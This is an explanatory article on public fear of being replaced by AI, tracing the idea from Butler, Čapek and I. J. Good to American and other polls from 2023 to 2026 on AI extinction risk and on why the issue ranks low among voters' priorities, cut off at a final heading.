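# Public fear of being replaced by AI, and how growing AI capability shapes attention to existential risk

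## What it means to fear replacement by machines

Fear of replacement by artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that computer systems will take over what people do, what makes people feel distinctive, or humanity's place as the dominant species. Pollsters measure it with surveys and psychologists with experiments. Much of this work comes from the United States, so figures for "the public" often describe Americans. The worry is much older than the technology. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, set out much of it in an 1863 letter to a newspaper, in which his best example of an advanced machine was a steamship.

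### Three different fears

"AI will replace us" can mean several things, and surveys and commentators often run them together.

For many people, the fear of being replaced by machines is about work. They fear that a machine will do their job more cheaply, and that they will lose their income and perhaps a trade that took years to learn. Others fear that machines will become good at making jokes, writing poems or consoling a friend, which people often name when asked what sets humans apart. Even if no one lost income, fewer abilities would then be unique to humans. Some people fear for the species as a whole, that humans will lose control of their own affairs to machines or die out.

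Take a bookkeeper who expects software to do her job within five years. She never thought that reconciling invoices was what made her human, and extinction by AI strikes her as a film plot. Her fear is real and it is entirely about her livelihood. Her retired father, who has no job to lose, may lie awake over extinction. (Psychologists often draw the line elsewhere. They count a danger to jobs, resources or physical safety as a "realistic threat" and a danger to the sense that humans are special as an "identity threat", which would put the bookkeeper and her father in the same box.)

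A survey question that asks only whether AI will "replace humans" combines these fears in one answer, which is a problem because different evidence bears on each. Unemployment figures can raise or ease the fear of losing work, at least in hindsight, but they don't show whether a machine's poem takes something away from poets. For the fear of extinction, there are no past cases to count.

### Existential risk, superintelligence and capability growth

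An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning, and his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) applies it to anything that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the drastic and permanent destruction of that life's potential to develop well.

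*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, explains why the word "premature" is needed. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the catastrophe would be to die out early. Extinction alone is too narrow a definition, since people could survive and still lose nearly everything. Bostrom therefore adds other classes: a humanity that never reaches the technology it could have had, one that reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, and one that reaches it in good shape and then permanently ruins its prospects.

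Bostrom ranks these risks by severity and scope. A fatal car crash is as severe as possible for the person in the car, but its scope is one life. An existential risk is just as severe and affects all, or almost all, future generations. To show how much scope matters, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because killing the last one per cent would also prevent all future generations.

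If Parfit was right about most people, a philosopher and a survey respondent can use the same words for different worries. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity may be thinking of her own death and her children's, and hardly at all of the next million years. The philosopher and the respondent may also mean different things by "humanity". Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*, and he allows that our descendants could change into something else without any catastrophe, depending on what they became. Read literally, his definition leaves open whether a world of flourishing machines and no people would count as extinction, though he warns that an intelligent successor need not have the qualities we have reason to value. Most survey respondents probably use "humanity" to mean people.

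Bostrom thinks most existential risk in the coming century comes from human activity, and much of it from technologies that do not exist yet, including machine intelligence. He describes these as "threats we have no track record of surviving". Experts, like everyone else, rely heavily on judgment to estimate how likely these threats are.

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without causing much alarm, because they can only play chess. A superintelligence would also be better than humans at planning, persuasion and scientific research, including research on how to build AI.

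Capability growth is the increase over time in what AI systems can do, as tests measure it or as people see it in use. Test scores can improve without a change in everyday experience. A new system may do far better than the last one on a mathematics exam while someone who uses it to write emails notices no difference. Capability can also grow for years without reaching superintelligence, and software short of that level, such as a decent accounting program, can replace a bookkeeper.

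### Concern and salience

Early in a telephone survey, an interviewer asks a man what he thinks is the most important problem facing the country, and he names prices, then immigration. Ten minutes later, the interviewer asks how concerned he is about AI, and he says "very concerned," though he had not thought of AI until the interviewer brought it up.

His answer of "very concerned" is consistent with his earlier silence about AI. It records his concern, which is the worry people report when a survey asks them about a named danger. His silence has to do with salience, or how readily a danger comes to mind unprompted and how much it weighs against other issues. A survey can find a great deal of concern where there is very little salience, because a respondent can be very concerned about twenty things in a row, but those things compete for salience. Good Authority, a site where political scientists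 write for general readers, points out that people have limited time and mental bandwidth, so an issue's importance is always relative to that of other issues.

To measure salience, pollsters often use an open-ended priority question, which asks for the most important problem without offering a list. The method is attractive because respondents who name AI have thought of it themselves. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) have asked 10,492 people in the United States such a question since 2023. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports that the economy and inflation were the top concern across party lines.

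Answers to the standard American question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", also depend partly on its wording. Few people had been giving global warming or the environment as their answer, but a new version of the question in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) brought out more concern. The words "this country" and "today" could steer people away from naming dangers that are worldwide and mostly in the future, such as climate change and especially human extinction.

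Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, compared answers to the two questions and found them strikingly similar. Both mostly followed how badly things seemed to be going in an area at the time. They concluded that a good measure of how important an issue is to people "remains elusive". It is therefore unclear what it means when a respondent doesn't mention AI in an open-ended answer. They may think AI is trivial, or they may think it is the most serious issue of the century but leave it out because, as far as they can tell, nothing has gone wrong yet.

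### The fear before the machines

Butler obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he reached New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century. In June 1863, he applied Darwin's theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, written under the pseudonym Cellarius.

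He argued that machines descend from one another much as animals do. The pocket watch, for example, descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection, and people keep adding self-regulating parts, which he thought would one day be to the machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He predicted that, over the ages, humans would find themselves the inferior race.

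The future Butler drew from this is oddly comfortable. Humans become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to humans. They survive, and probably live better than before, since the machines still need people to build and repair them. Job loss isn't the worry either, as Butler complains that more men every day spend their lives tending machines. Humans lose only their supremacy, but he considers that bad enough to demand the destruction of every machine on earth. His tone is mock-solemn, and it is hard to tell how far he meant it. Whether such a future would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense depends on how much a well-kept but subordinate species has lost.

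The Czech writer Karel Čapek combined all three fears in his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot" and reached the English stage in a 1923 version. The play begins with the fear of losing work. An engineer at the factory boasts that one Robot replaces two and a half workmen, and the builder Alquist foresees that every worker in the world will be unemployed. The general manager agrees but calls this liberation, because goods will cost next to nothing and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist replies that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness", a worry about what people are for that has little to do with their wages.

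Ten years later, women have stopped bearing children, and one of the scientists explains that "people are becoming superfluous". Universities petition for limits on the manufacture of Robots, but shareholders refuse, governments want more Robots for their armies, and nobody has the courage to demand a halt. The Robots then order the killing of all mankind and spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands.

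Čapek's Robots are made of artificial flesh, and nobody in 1920 could build anything like them. By the middle of the century computers existed, and the idea moved from satire and the stage to people who worked with them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes a 1951 prediction by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control. He cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* as an illustration.

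I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been Turing's chief statistician for much of the Second World War, proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay he dated to 1965, describes a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's ultraintelligent machine is roughly what people now call a superintelligence.

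Irving John Good was hopeful about superintelligent machines. His essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage nearly always drop this condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* also leaves it out, ending the sentence just before it. The same collection includes Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

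In 1960, IBM asked I. J. Good to evaluate the Perceptron, a program on a room-sized IBM computer that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. Within a few years, he had reasoned from it to the idea of ultraintelligence. Barrat notes that in 1962 Good also predicted that the efficiency of "low-grade robots" designed by the main machines would cause unemployment.

Good later changed his mind about this hope. In 1998, at eighty-two, he wrote a short autobiographical note in the third person, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant. In it, Good suspected that the word "survival" in the essay's opening sentence should now be "extinction". The reason he gave was that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, rather than that computers had improved enormously in the thirty-odd years since the essay.

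Butler, Čapek and Good were unusually imaginative writers, so their work is not evidence of what the wider public feared. It does show that people can fear replacement by machines that nobody yet knows how to build. A pocket watch was enough to prompt Butler's speculation. The fear therefore doesn't require capable machines, but they could still determine how many people share it, what form it takes and whether people think of it when no pollster has mentioned AI.

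## How many people think AI could end humanity

Published figures for how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity range from about a quarter to about three quarters. In a poll from around the start of June 2026, 27% of registered voters said human extinction because of AI was likely, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

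Four months of news about AI may explain some of that gap, but polls taken within a few weeks of each other differ almost as much. In mid-September, the London research firm Public First conducted a poll for Politico that asked Americans how much risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The answers of moderate risk or higher add up to 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds to about two-thirds. In October, an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

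Two earlier polls fall in between. The polling company YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned in April 2023, and Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The results differ mostly because the pollsters asked different questions and combined different numbers of answer options. In the table, words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers | Combined figure |
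|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens, online | How much does "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" concern you? | Very concerned 18%, somewhat concerned 28% (10% had already called it impossible) | 46% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults, online | How likely is it that this prediction will come true "at some point in the future": "AI will destroy humanity"? | Very likely 20%, somewhat likely 34%, not very likely 32%, not likely at all 14% | 53% (after rounding) |
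| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, online | How much risk is there that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | US adults, national | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35%, not so concerned 14%, not concerned at all 11% | 73% |
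| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | US adults, Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | How much risk is there of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | "High risk" 33% | 33% |

### Worry, risk and likelihood

The concern figures from 2023 and from Quinnipiac don't measure how many people expect AI to end humanity, because worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as on how likely it is. Human extinction would be so bad that people can reasonably worry about it while thinking it unlikely, just as a parent can be very worried about her son's peanut allergy while putting the chance of a fatal reaction at one in ten thousand.

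In 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it. Likelihood and concern differed more for some other dangers. For example, 62% thought an "act of God" was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it.

The 73% figure comes from the question with the mildest wording of the five. A danger can threaten human survival without ending it, and "could potentially" weakens the claim further. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly turn out fine could honestly answer "somewhat concerned."

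Politico asked respondents how large they thought the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. Only 17% thought it almost certain, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure correctly adds up all three groups, and "could" is broad enough to cover them. But the majority depends on counting the moderate group, which was the largest of the three. Without it, the figure is 37%.

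Nobody knows what those respondents meant by a moderate risk. Two people who both saw a 2% chance of AI ending humanity might have given the poll different answers, because one considered that chance moderate and the other considered it enormous.

Poll respondents may call an outcome "likely" even if they don't think it will probably happen. The 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll asked respondents about five AI predictions in a row. 61% called it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% called it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both predictions likely. The two can be reconciled with some effort, but it seems more plausible that many people took "somewhat likely" to mean "I could see that happening."

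The pollsters had also just asked what effect AI would have on humanity as a whole, and 47% expected a mostly negative one. A larger share, 53%, then said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The earlier question offered a middle answer, which 29% chose, and "not sure," which 13% chose. The question about destruction offered neither, so people without a view had to pick a side. It also had no deadline beyond "at some point in the future."

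The polls from September and October 2026 agree much more closely if the middle answers are left out. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were "very concerned", while 37% chose one of the two highest answers in Politico's and 33% chose "high risk" in ABC's. Part of this agreement may be coincidence, since being very concerned is different from seeing a high risk. Still, about a third of American adults seem to have chosen a strong answer that autumn, however pollsters worded the question. Another quarter to a third chose a milder answer, and headlines report a minority or a large majority depending mainly on whether their writers count this group.

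### How YouGov checked its own question

YouGov first asked about AI and extinction a few days before the April 2023 poll in the table, in a survey of 20,810 adults. It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Respondents had already answered questions about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and about an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders asked for a six-month pause in some AI development. The question about the letter mentioned the leaders' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", which may well have made respondents more inclined to worry about such risks.

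After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov dropped the question about AI overtaking people from the new poll and moved the one about the pause to a later point. The new poll first asked how likely humanity was to end within the next 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and then how likely AI was to be the cause. It put the question about concern only to people who hadn't said AI was impossible as a cause. It also listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction. The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

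That is good evidence that the alarming lead-in did not produce the first result, but weaker evidence about the effect of any single change, because some of the changes could have cancelled each other out. Screening out people who thought AI extinction impossible should have lowered concern, while several minutes of questions about the end of the human race may have raised it. Both polls also asked about concern and counted "very" and "somewhat" together, so the check could not show how a different kind of question would have changed the result.

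YouGov ran a cleaner test on the proposed pause by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the question. With no arguments mentioned, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% when the question included the technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. The version with only the leaders' fears had drawn 69% support in the first poll, shortly after the letter came out, so the short time between polls and the different sample mattered more than the arguments did.

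The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people regard AI systems, asked about extinction in two ways in its 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). It found that 48% of respondents were concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 52% were concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The second statement is far weaker because it only calls extinction possible, but the share concerned was only four points higher. Respondents seem to have reacted to the general idea of AI ending humanity, which both statements share.

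Small changes in wording therefore have little effect on the results, provided that the pollster asks about the same reaction and counts the same answers. Results vary somewhat more over time. On the 2023 question about concern, MarketingProfs reports 36% for a YouGov poll from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Including the 46% from 2023, these results span ten points, while the polls of September and October 2026 differ by forty.

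In YouGov's second poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of the end of humanity, by the share of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned about each. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%) ranked below AI.

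The quarter of people who said they were concerned about aliens presumably do not live in fear of an invasion, so a fair amount of the concern reported in the poll comes from people who treat "somewhat concerned" as the polite answer to a question about extinction. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. AI's 21-point lead over aliens is more informative than the 46% alone, because the same people judged both dangers on the same scale.

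Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, even though that is only one way the human race could end. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Concern about extinction by nuclear weapons was 23 points higher than general concern, while concern about extinction by AI was only three points higher, about the poll's margin of error. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, which creates some of the concern that polls record.

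In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov didn't name AI, and respondents could also have had nuclear weapons or engineered viruses in mind, so the figure should be higher than the one for AI alone. But it was about the same as the 43% for AI in June 2025.

### What agreement can and cannot show

People also tend to agree with the statements pollsters give them. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% were opposed when the question asked about opposing such regulation instead. The two shares add up to 108%, which suggests that some people would have agreed with either statement. The same tendency probably adds a few points to the result of every poll that asks people whether they agree with a frightening claim.

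Respondents who agree that AI could end humanity may not all mean extinction. Jerry Hildenbrand, a weekly consumer technology columnist, discussed the Yahoo/YouGov results in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). He thinks machines are not intelligent and never were, and he doesn't expect killer robots, but he would have answered mostly as the majority did. He imagines the fall of humanity as a society so full of convincing fakes and scams that hardly anyone seems sane. That may be a reasonable fear, but it is not extinction, and a pollster would have counted him among the people who think AI will destroy humanity.

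A high figure in these polls shows that most Americans don't dismiss the idea. In 2023, only 10% called extinction by AI impossible. Comparing answers to the same question can also show that one group worries more than another, or that worry has grown since the question was last asked. But the answers can't show how likely people think extinction is, or whether they had thought about it before the interviewer raised it.

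Polls from campaign groups need the same scrutiny as any others, plus attention to what the group hopes to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had led the open letter asking for a pause, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone could agree with that while expecting proper safeguards to prevent a disaster, or while thinking of mass unemployment. The finding supports the institute's case for safeguards reasonably well, but it doesn't measure how many people fear extinction.

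A pollster's motives don't settle whether its numbers are wrong. The Sentience Institute draws lessons from its surveys for people who want stricter AI policy. Its figure for the possibility of AI ending the human race was 52%, compared with 46% when YouGov, a commercial pollster, used the same wording. That six-point difference is real, but much smaller than the gap between the polls that news organisations paid for in autumn 2026. Those organisations also have an interest in the results, because a frightened majority makes a better story than a divided country.

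### Who is worried

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put the shares at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

Other polls from 2026 also found more concern among Democrats, though the gap varied with the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, according to The Express Tribune. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, while 29% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters saw a moderate risk. Nearly all of the gap came from the answer in between, a significant risk, which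 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. In the ABC poll, which counted only "high risk" answers, the figures were 40% for Democrats, 34% for independents and 24% for Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH.

In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Much of this gap reflected young adults' greater concern about the end of the human race in general (62% against 29%). They also worried more about asteroids, climate change and aliens. Nuclear weapons and world war were the only threats that worried both groups equally, perhaps because older people had lived with them for decades.

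Young people may not be the more worried group outside the United States. *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, describes an online survey that asked 1,800 adults whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Overall, 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified. The share who considered them justified rose with each age group, from 49% of people aged 18 to 29 to 68% of those over 60. The comparison with the American polls is rough, because losing control of AI is a milder prospect than extinction and calling a fear justified is different from having it.

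There is little evidence on how men's and women's views differ. The Express Tribune mentions only that both men and women were concerned. In a 2018 survey discussed below, 39% of American men but only 25% of American women supported developing machines that could outperform people at most work. However, in a 2024 Swedish survey, men's odds of belonging to a group that expected serious harm from AI, rather than to an optimistic group, were about one and a half times women's.

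The fear doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with AI. YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Their concern about nuclear weapons was almost identical. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall, according to MarketingProfs. Using AI may make people more worried, but younger people probably use it more than older people, which alone could explain much of the difference.

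The Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) suggests that people who expect one harm from AI tend to expect others. The researchers grouped respondents by their pattern of answers to five predictions. In the largest group, about 47% of the sample, nearly everyone expected medical breakthroughs and only 11% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. In the second largest, about 42% of the sample, most people also expected medical breakthroughs, but 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, about 70% expected a very large rise in unemployment, and 69% expected a serious deterioration of democracy.

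### People with AI, or AI by itself

The philosophers and engineers who first wrote about machines overtaking humanity mostly meant machines that act on their own, but many Americans who worry about AI and human survival seem more concerned about people using AI to do harm. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned respondents more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step). Another 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

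In the same poll, 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Only 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents, so at least 40% of adults, more than half of those worried about survival, did not pick autonomous agents as the greater danger.

The forced choice leaves out people who fear both about equally, some of whom may be among the 12% who gave no opinion. It also covered harm to humanity in general, not just extinction. Even so, the 73% can't be read as the share of Americans who fear a machine takeover. Someone who worries that terrorists will use AI to design a virus has a coherent fear about human survival, but may think the idea of a computer with its own plans is silly.

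### How soon people expect it

Several surveys have asked when people expect superintelligence, because someone who expects it in 2028 has more reason to think about it now than someone who expects it in 2128, even if both are "somewhat concerned."

The oldest of them is *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for which Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, before chatbots made AI familiar. They described "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today. The median respondent thought there was a 54% chance that it would exist by 2028.

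Zhang and Dafoe also asked what it would mean for humanity, and 12% chose the worst answer, "extremely bad", which mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22% thought it would be bad on balance, while 21% expected it to be good on balance and 5% extremely good. The 12% is far below the combined figures in the table, which run from 33% to 73%. The gap doesn't measure how much fear has changed since 2018, because these respondents had to choose the outcome they expected, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who thought extinction quite possible but a good outcome more likely would have been counted as expecting a good outcome.

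In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, Americans' median predictions were that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The institute deliberately left these terms undefined to learn how people understood them. The different timelines for general and human-level AI suggest that people interpreted the terms in various ways, since specialists often use the two to mean much the same thing. The two-year prediction was for 2025, but without a definition, nobody can judge whether it was correct.

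Swedes were far more doubtful. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 people to take part in a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Of these, 66% said AI development would not lead to superintelligent machines that humans could not control, which the researchers counted as "never." About 10% expected such machines within ten years, and another 11% only after more than twenty. Major medical breakthroughs were expected by 83%, most of them within ten years.

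A year later, 63% of Americans in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI, nearly twice the Swedish 34%. The two countries may differ that much, but the polls also offered different answers. Swedes had to choose between "will" and "will not", while Americans could choose "somewhat likely", as 38% did, or "very likely", as 25% did. Three quarters of the invited Swedes also didn't reply, and people with no interest in AI may have been the least likely to do so.

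In surveys that asked similar questions, AI researchers gave later dates for advanced AI than the public did. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and Fors Connolly and colleagues compared the answers with their own results. Taken together, the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, of machines that outperform humans at every task and do it more cheaply. Americans surveyed in 2018 gave slightly better than even odds by 2028, about two decades earlier. They were asked about a less capable machine, one that beats the median human at almost all tasks, but that probably doesn't account for a twenty-year gap. The AIMS respondents gave even earlier dates.

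The Swedish public and AI researchers answered different questions, which may explain why the Swedes look more cautious. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date for a 50% chance was 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job too, since jobs are made of tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked Swedes about machines that can perform all types of jobs, which is close to the question that gave 2116, and they suggest that this wording may have made respondents more sceptical. Since the change in question shifted AI researchers' estimates by 69 years, there is little reason to expect steadier answers from members of the public surveyed by phone.

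## Why a widely shared fear ranks low among public priorities

Most Americans who think AI is likely to end humanity don't treat it as one of their main political issues. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% called extinction because of AI likely, but Jain reports that only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. 25% of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

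Of the 27% of voters who thought AI would end humanity, about 93% had other priorities (25 of the 27 percentage points), though rounding could put the true share anywhere from 89% to 96%. Only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two priorities. Since 6% ranked AI that high altogether, roughly two thirds of them did not think it would end humanity.

Expecting extinction seems to have made surprisingly little difference to voters' priorities. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are too rough to show which group was more likely to do so.

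The Argument's headline says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. Each voter could pick only two issues, so someone who can't afford her health insurance and has a brother in the navy may have used both picks on those concerns, even if she also fears the end of the world.

### What people tell Gallup

Every month, Gallup asks a sample of American adults the standard open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. Gallup (2026) sorts the answers into several dozen categories, and the closest one to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". From January to July 2026, that category reached 1% once, in April. In the other six months it stayed below half a per cent, or fewer than six people in July's sample of 1,200. Respondents can name more than one problem, and July's answers add up to 133%, but hardly anyone named technology even as an additional problem.

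Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the results, shows the category at 1% in both August and September. The margin of error is about four points, so the rise from under half a per cent to 1% may not reflect a real change.

Gallup's next poll, after the congressional elections, ran from 4 to 19 November, according to UA.News' *US satisfaction falls to 18%, Gallup poll finds*. Scripps News' *Democrats get post-election boost as Americans remain negative on economy* reports that 20% named the cost of living or inflation, matching the highest reading in more than 40 years, and another 16% named the economy in general. Both outlets give figures only for economic answers, so their reports don't show whether the share naming technology changed from 1%.

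The figure may be low partly because of how Gallup categorises answers. It might file "AI is taking everyone's jobs" under technology or under "unemployment/jobs", and a complaint that a data centre has raised someone's electricity bill under the cost of living. The published table shows the categories but not what people said.

It does, however, limit how many answers about AI and jobs could have been recorded under other categories. Unemployment and jobs never exceeded 3% between January and September. Even if all of those answers were about AI, that category and the technology category together would have come to about 3% at most. The "other non-economic" category was larger, at 5% in September, but coders had little reason to put AI there when they had a technology category. The technology figure may also overstate mentions of AI, because it can include complaints about smartphones and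 social media.

How pollsters group answers matters more for the problems at the top. In September, 30% of Gallup's respondents named the government or poor leadership, more than any other single answer. Economic problems totaled 31%, but only when Gallup combined eleven separate categories, including inflation, fuel prices and taxes. Which problem ranks first therefore depends on how finely the answers are divided. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026), another American series, had the economy in first place in May. But Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Americans put politics first in a 2025 Gallup survey of 107 countries, as did people in only eight other countries. People elsewhere seem to be concerned mostly with economic problems, which would leave them little more attention for AI than Americans have.

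### AI in the 2026 midterms

Before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, several pollsters gave voters a list of issues. Voters picked AI from these lists far more often than people named it in response to Gallup's open-ended question.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives a figure of 35% from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* describes the list of 11 topics in Gallup's midterm voter survey, and EconoTimes reports a Gallup result for the construction of data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. Data centre construction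 is a much narrower subject than AI.

| Survey | Sample | What voters said about each issue | Item on AI | Result for that item | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, published 8 October | Registered voters | "Very important" to their vote (16 issues) | Artificial intelligence | 44% | Economy 84% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October, in EconoTimes | 1,119 adults | Among the most important issues in their vote | Artificial intelligence | 35% | Economy 85% |
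| Gallup, 1–19 October, in UA.News and EconoTimes | 1,057 registered voters | "Extremely important" to their vote (11 topics) | Construction of data centres | 30% | Economy and health care 50% each |

AI came eleventh of the sixteen issues on Pew's list, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. Pew let voters call as many issues very important as they liked, and 44% said this of AI. The percentages for all sixteen issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. The Argument's voters had to choose two issues, and only 6% chose AI. Gallup's respondents had to think of an issue themselves, and 1% or less named AI.

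Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026), an overview of the campaign, reports that a September poll by Emerson College placed AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, alongside the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, fuel prices and immigration. But in an open-ended Pew question cited in the same overview, the economy came first by a long way and government ethics came second with 9%, so AI can't have been above 9%.

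In the Pew survey, 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote. Some of this gap probably has little to do with AI, because Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports this pattern in Gallup's survey, and in Pew's, Democrats gave the higher rating to twelve of the sixteen issues.

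Voters who called AI important to their vote may have been thinking of issues other than extinction, such as data centres. In a Pew Research Center survey, 61% of voters said they disliked politicians who support building data centres nearby, while 8% said they liked them. Even among Republican voters, three times as many disliked them as liked them.

### Competition and the finite pool of worry

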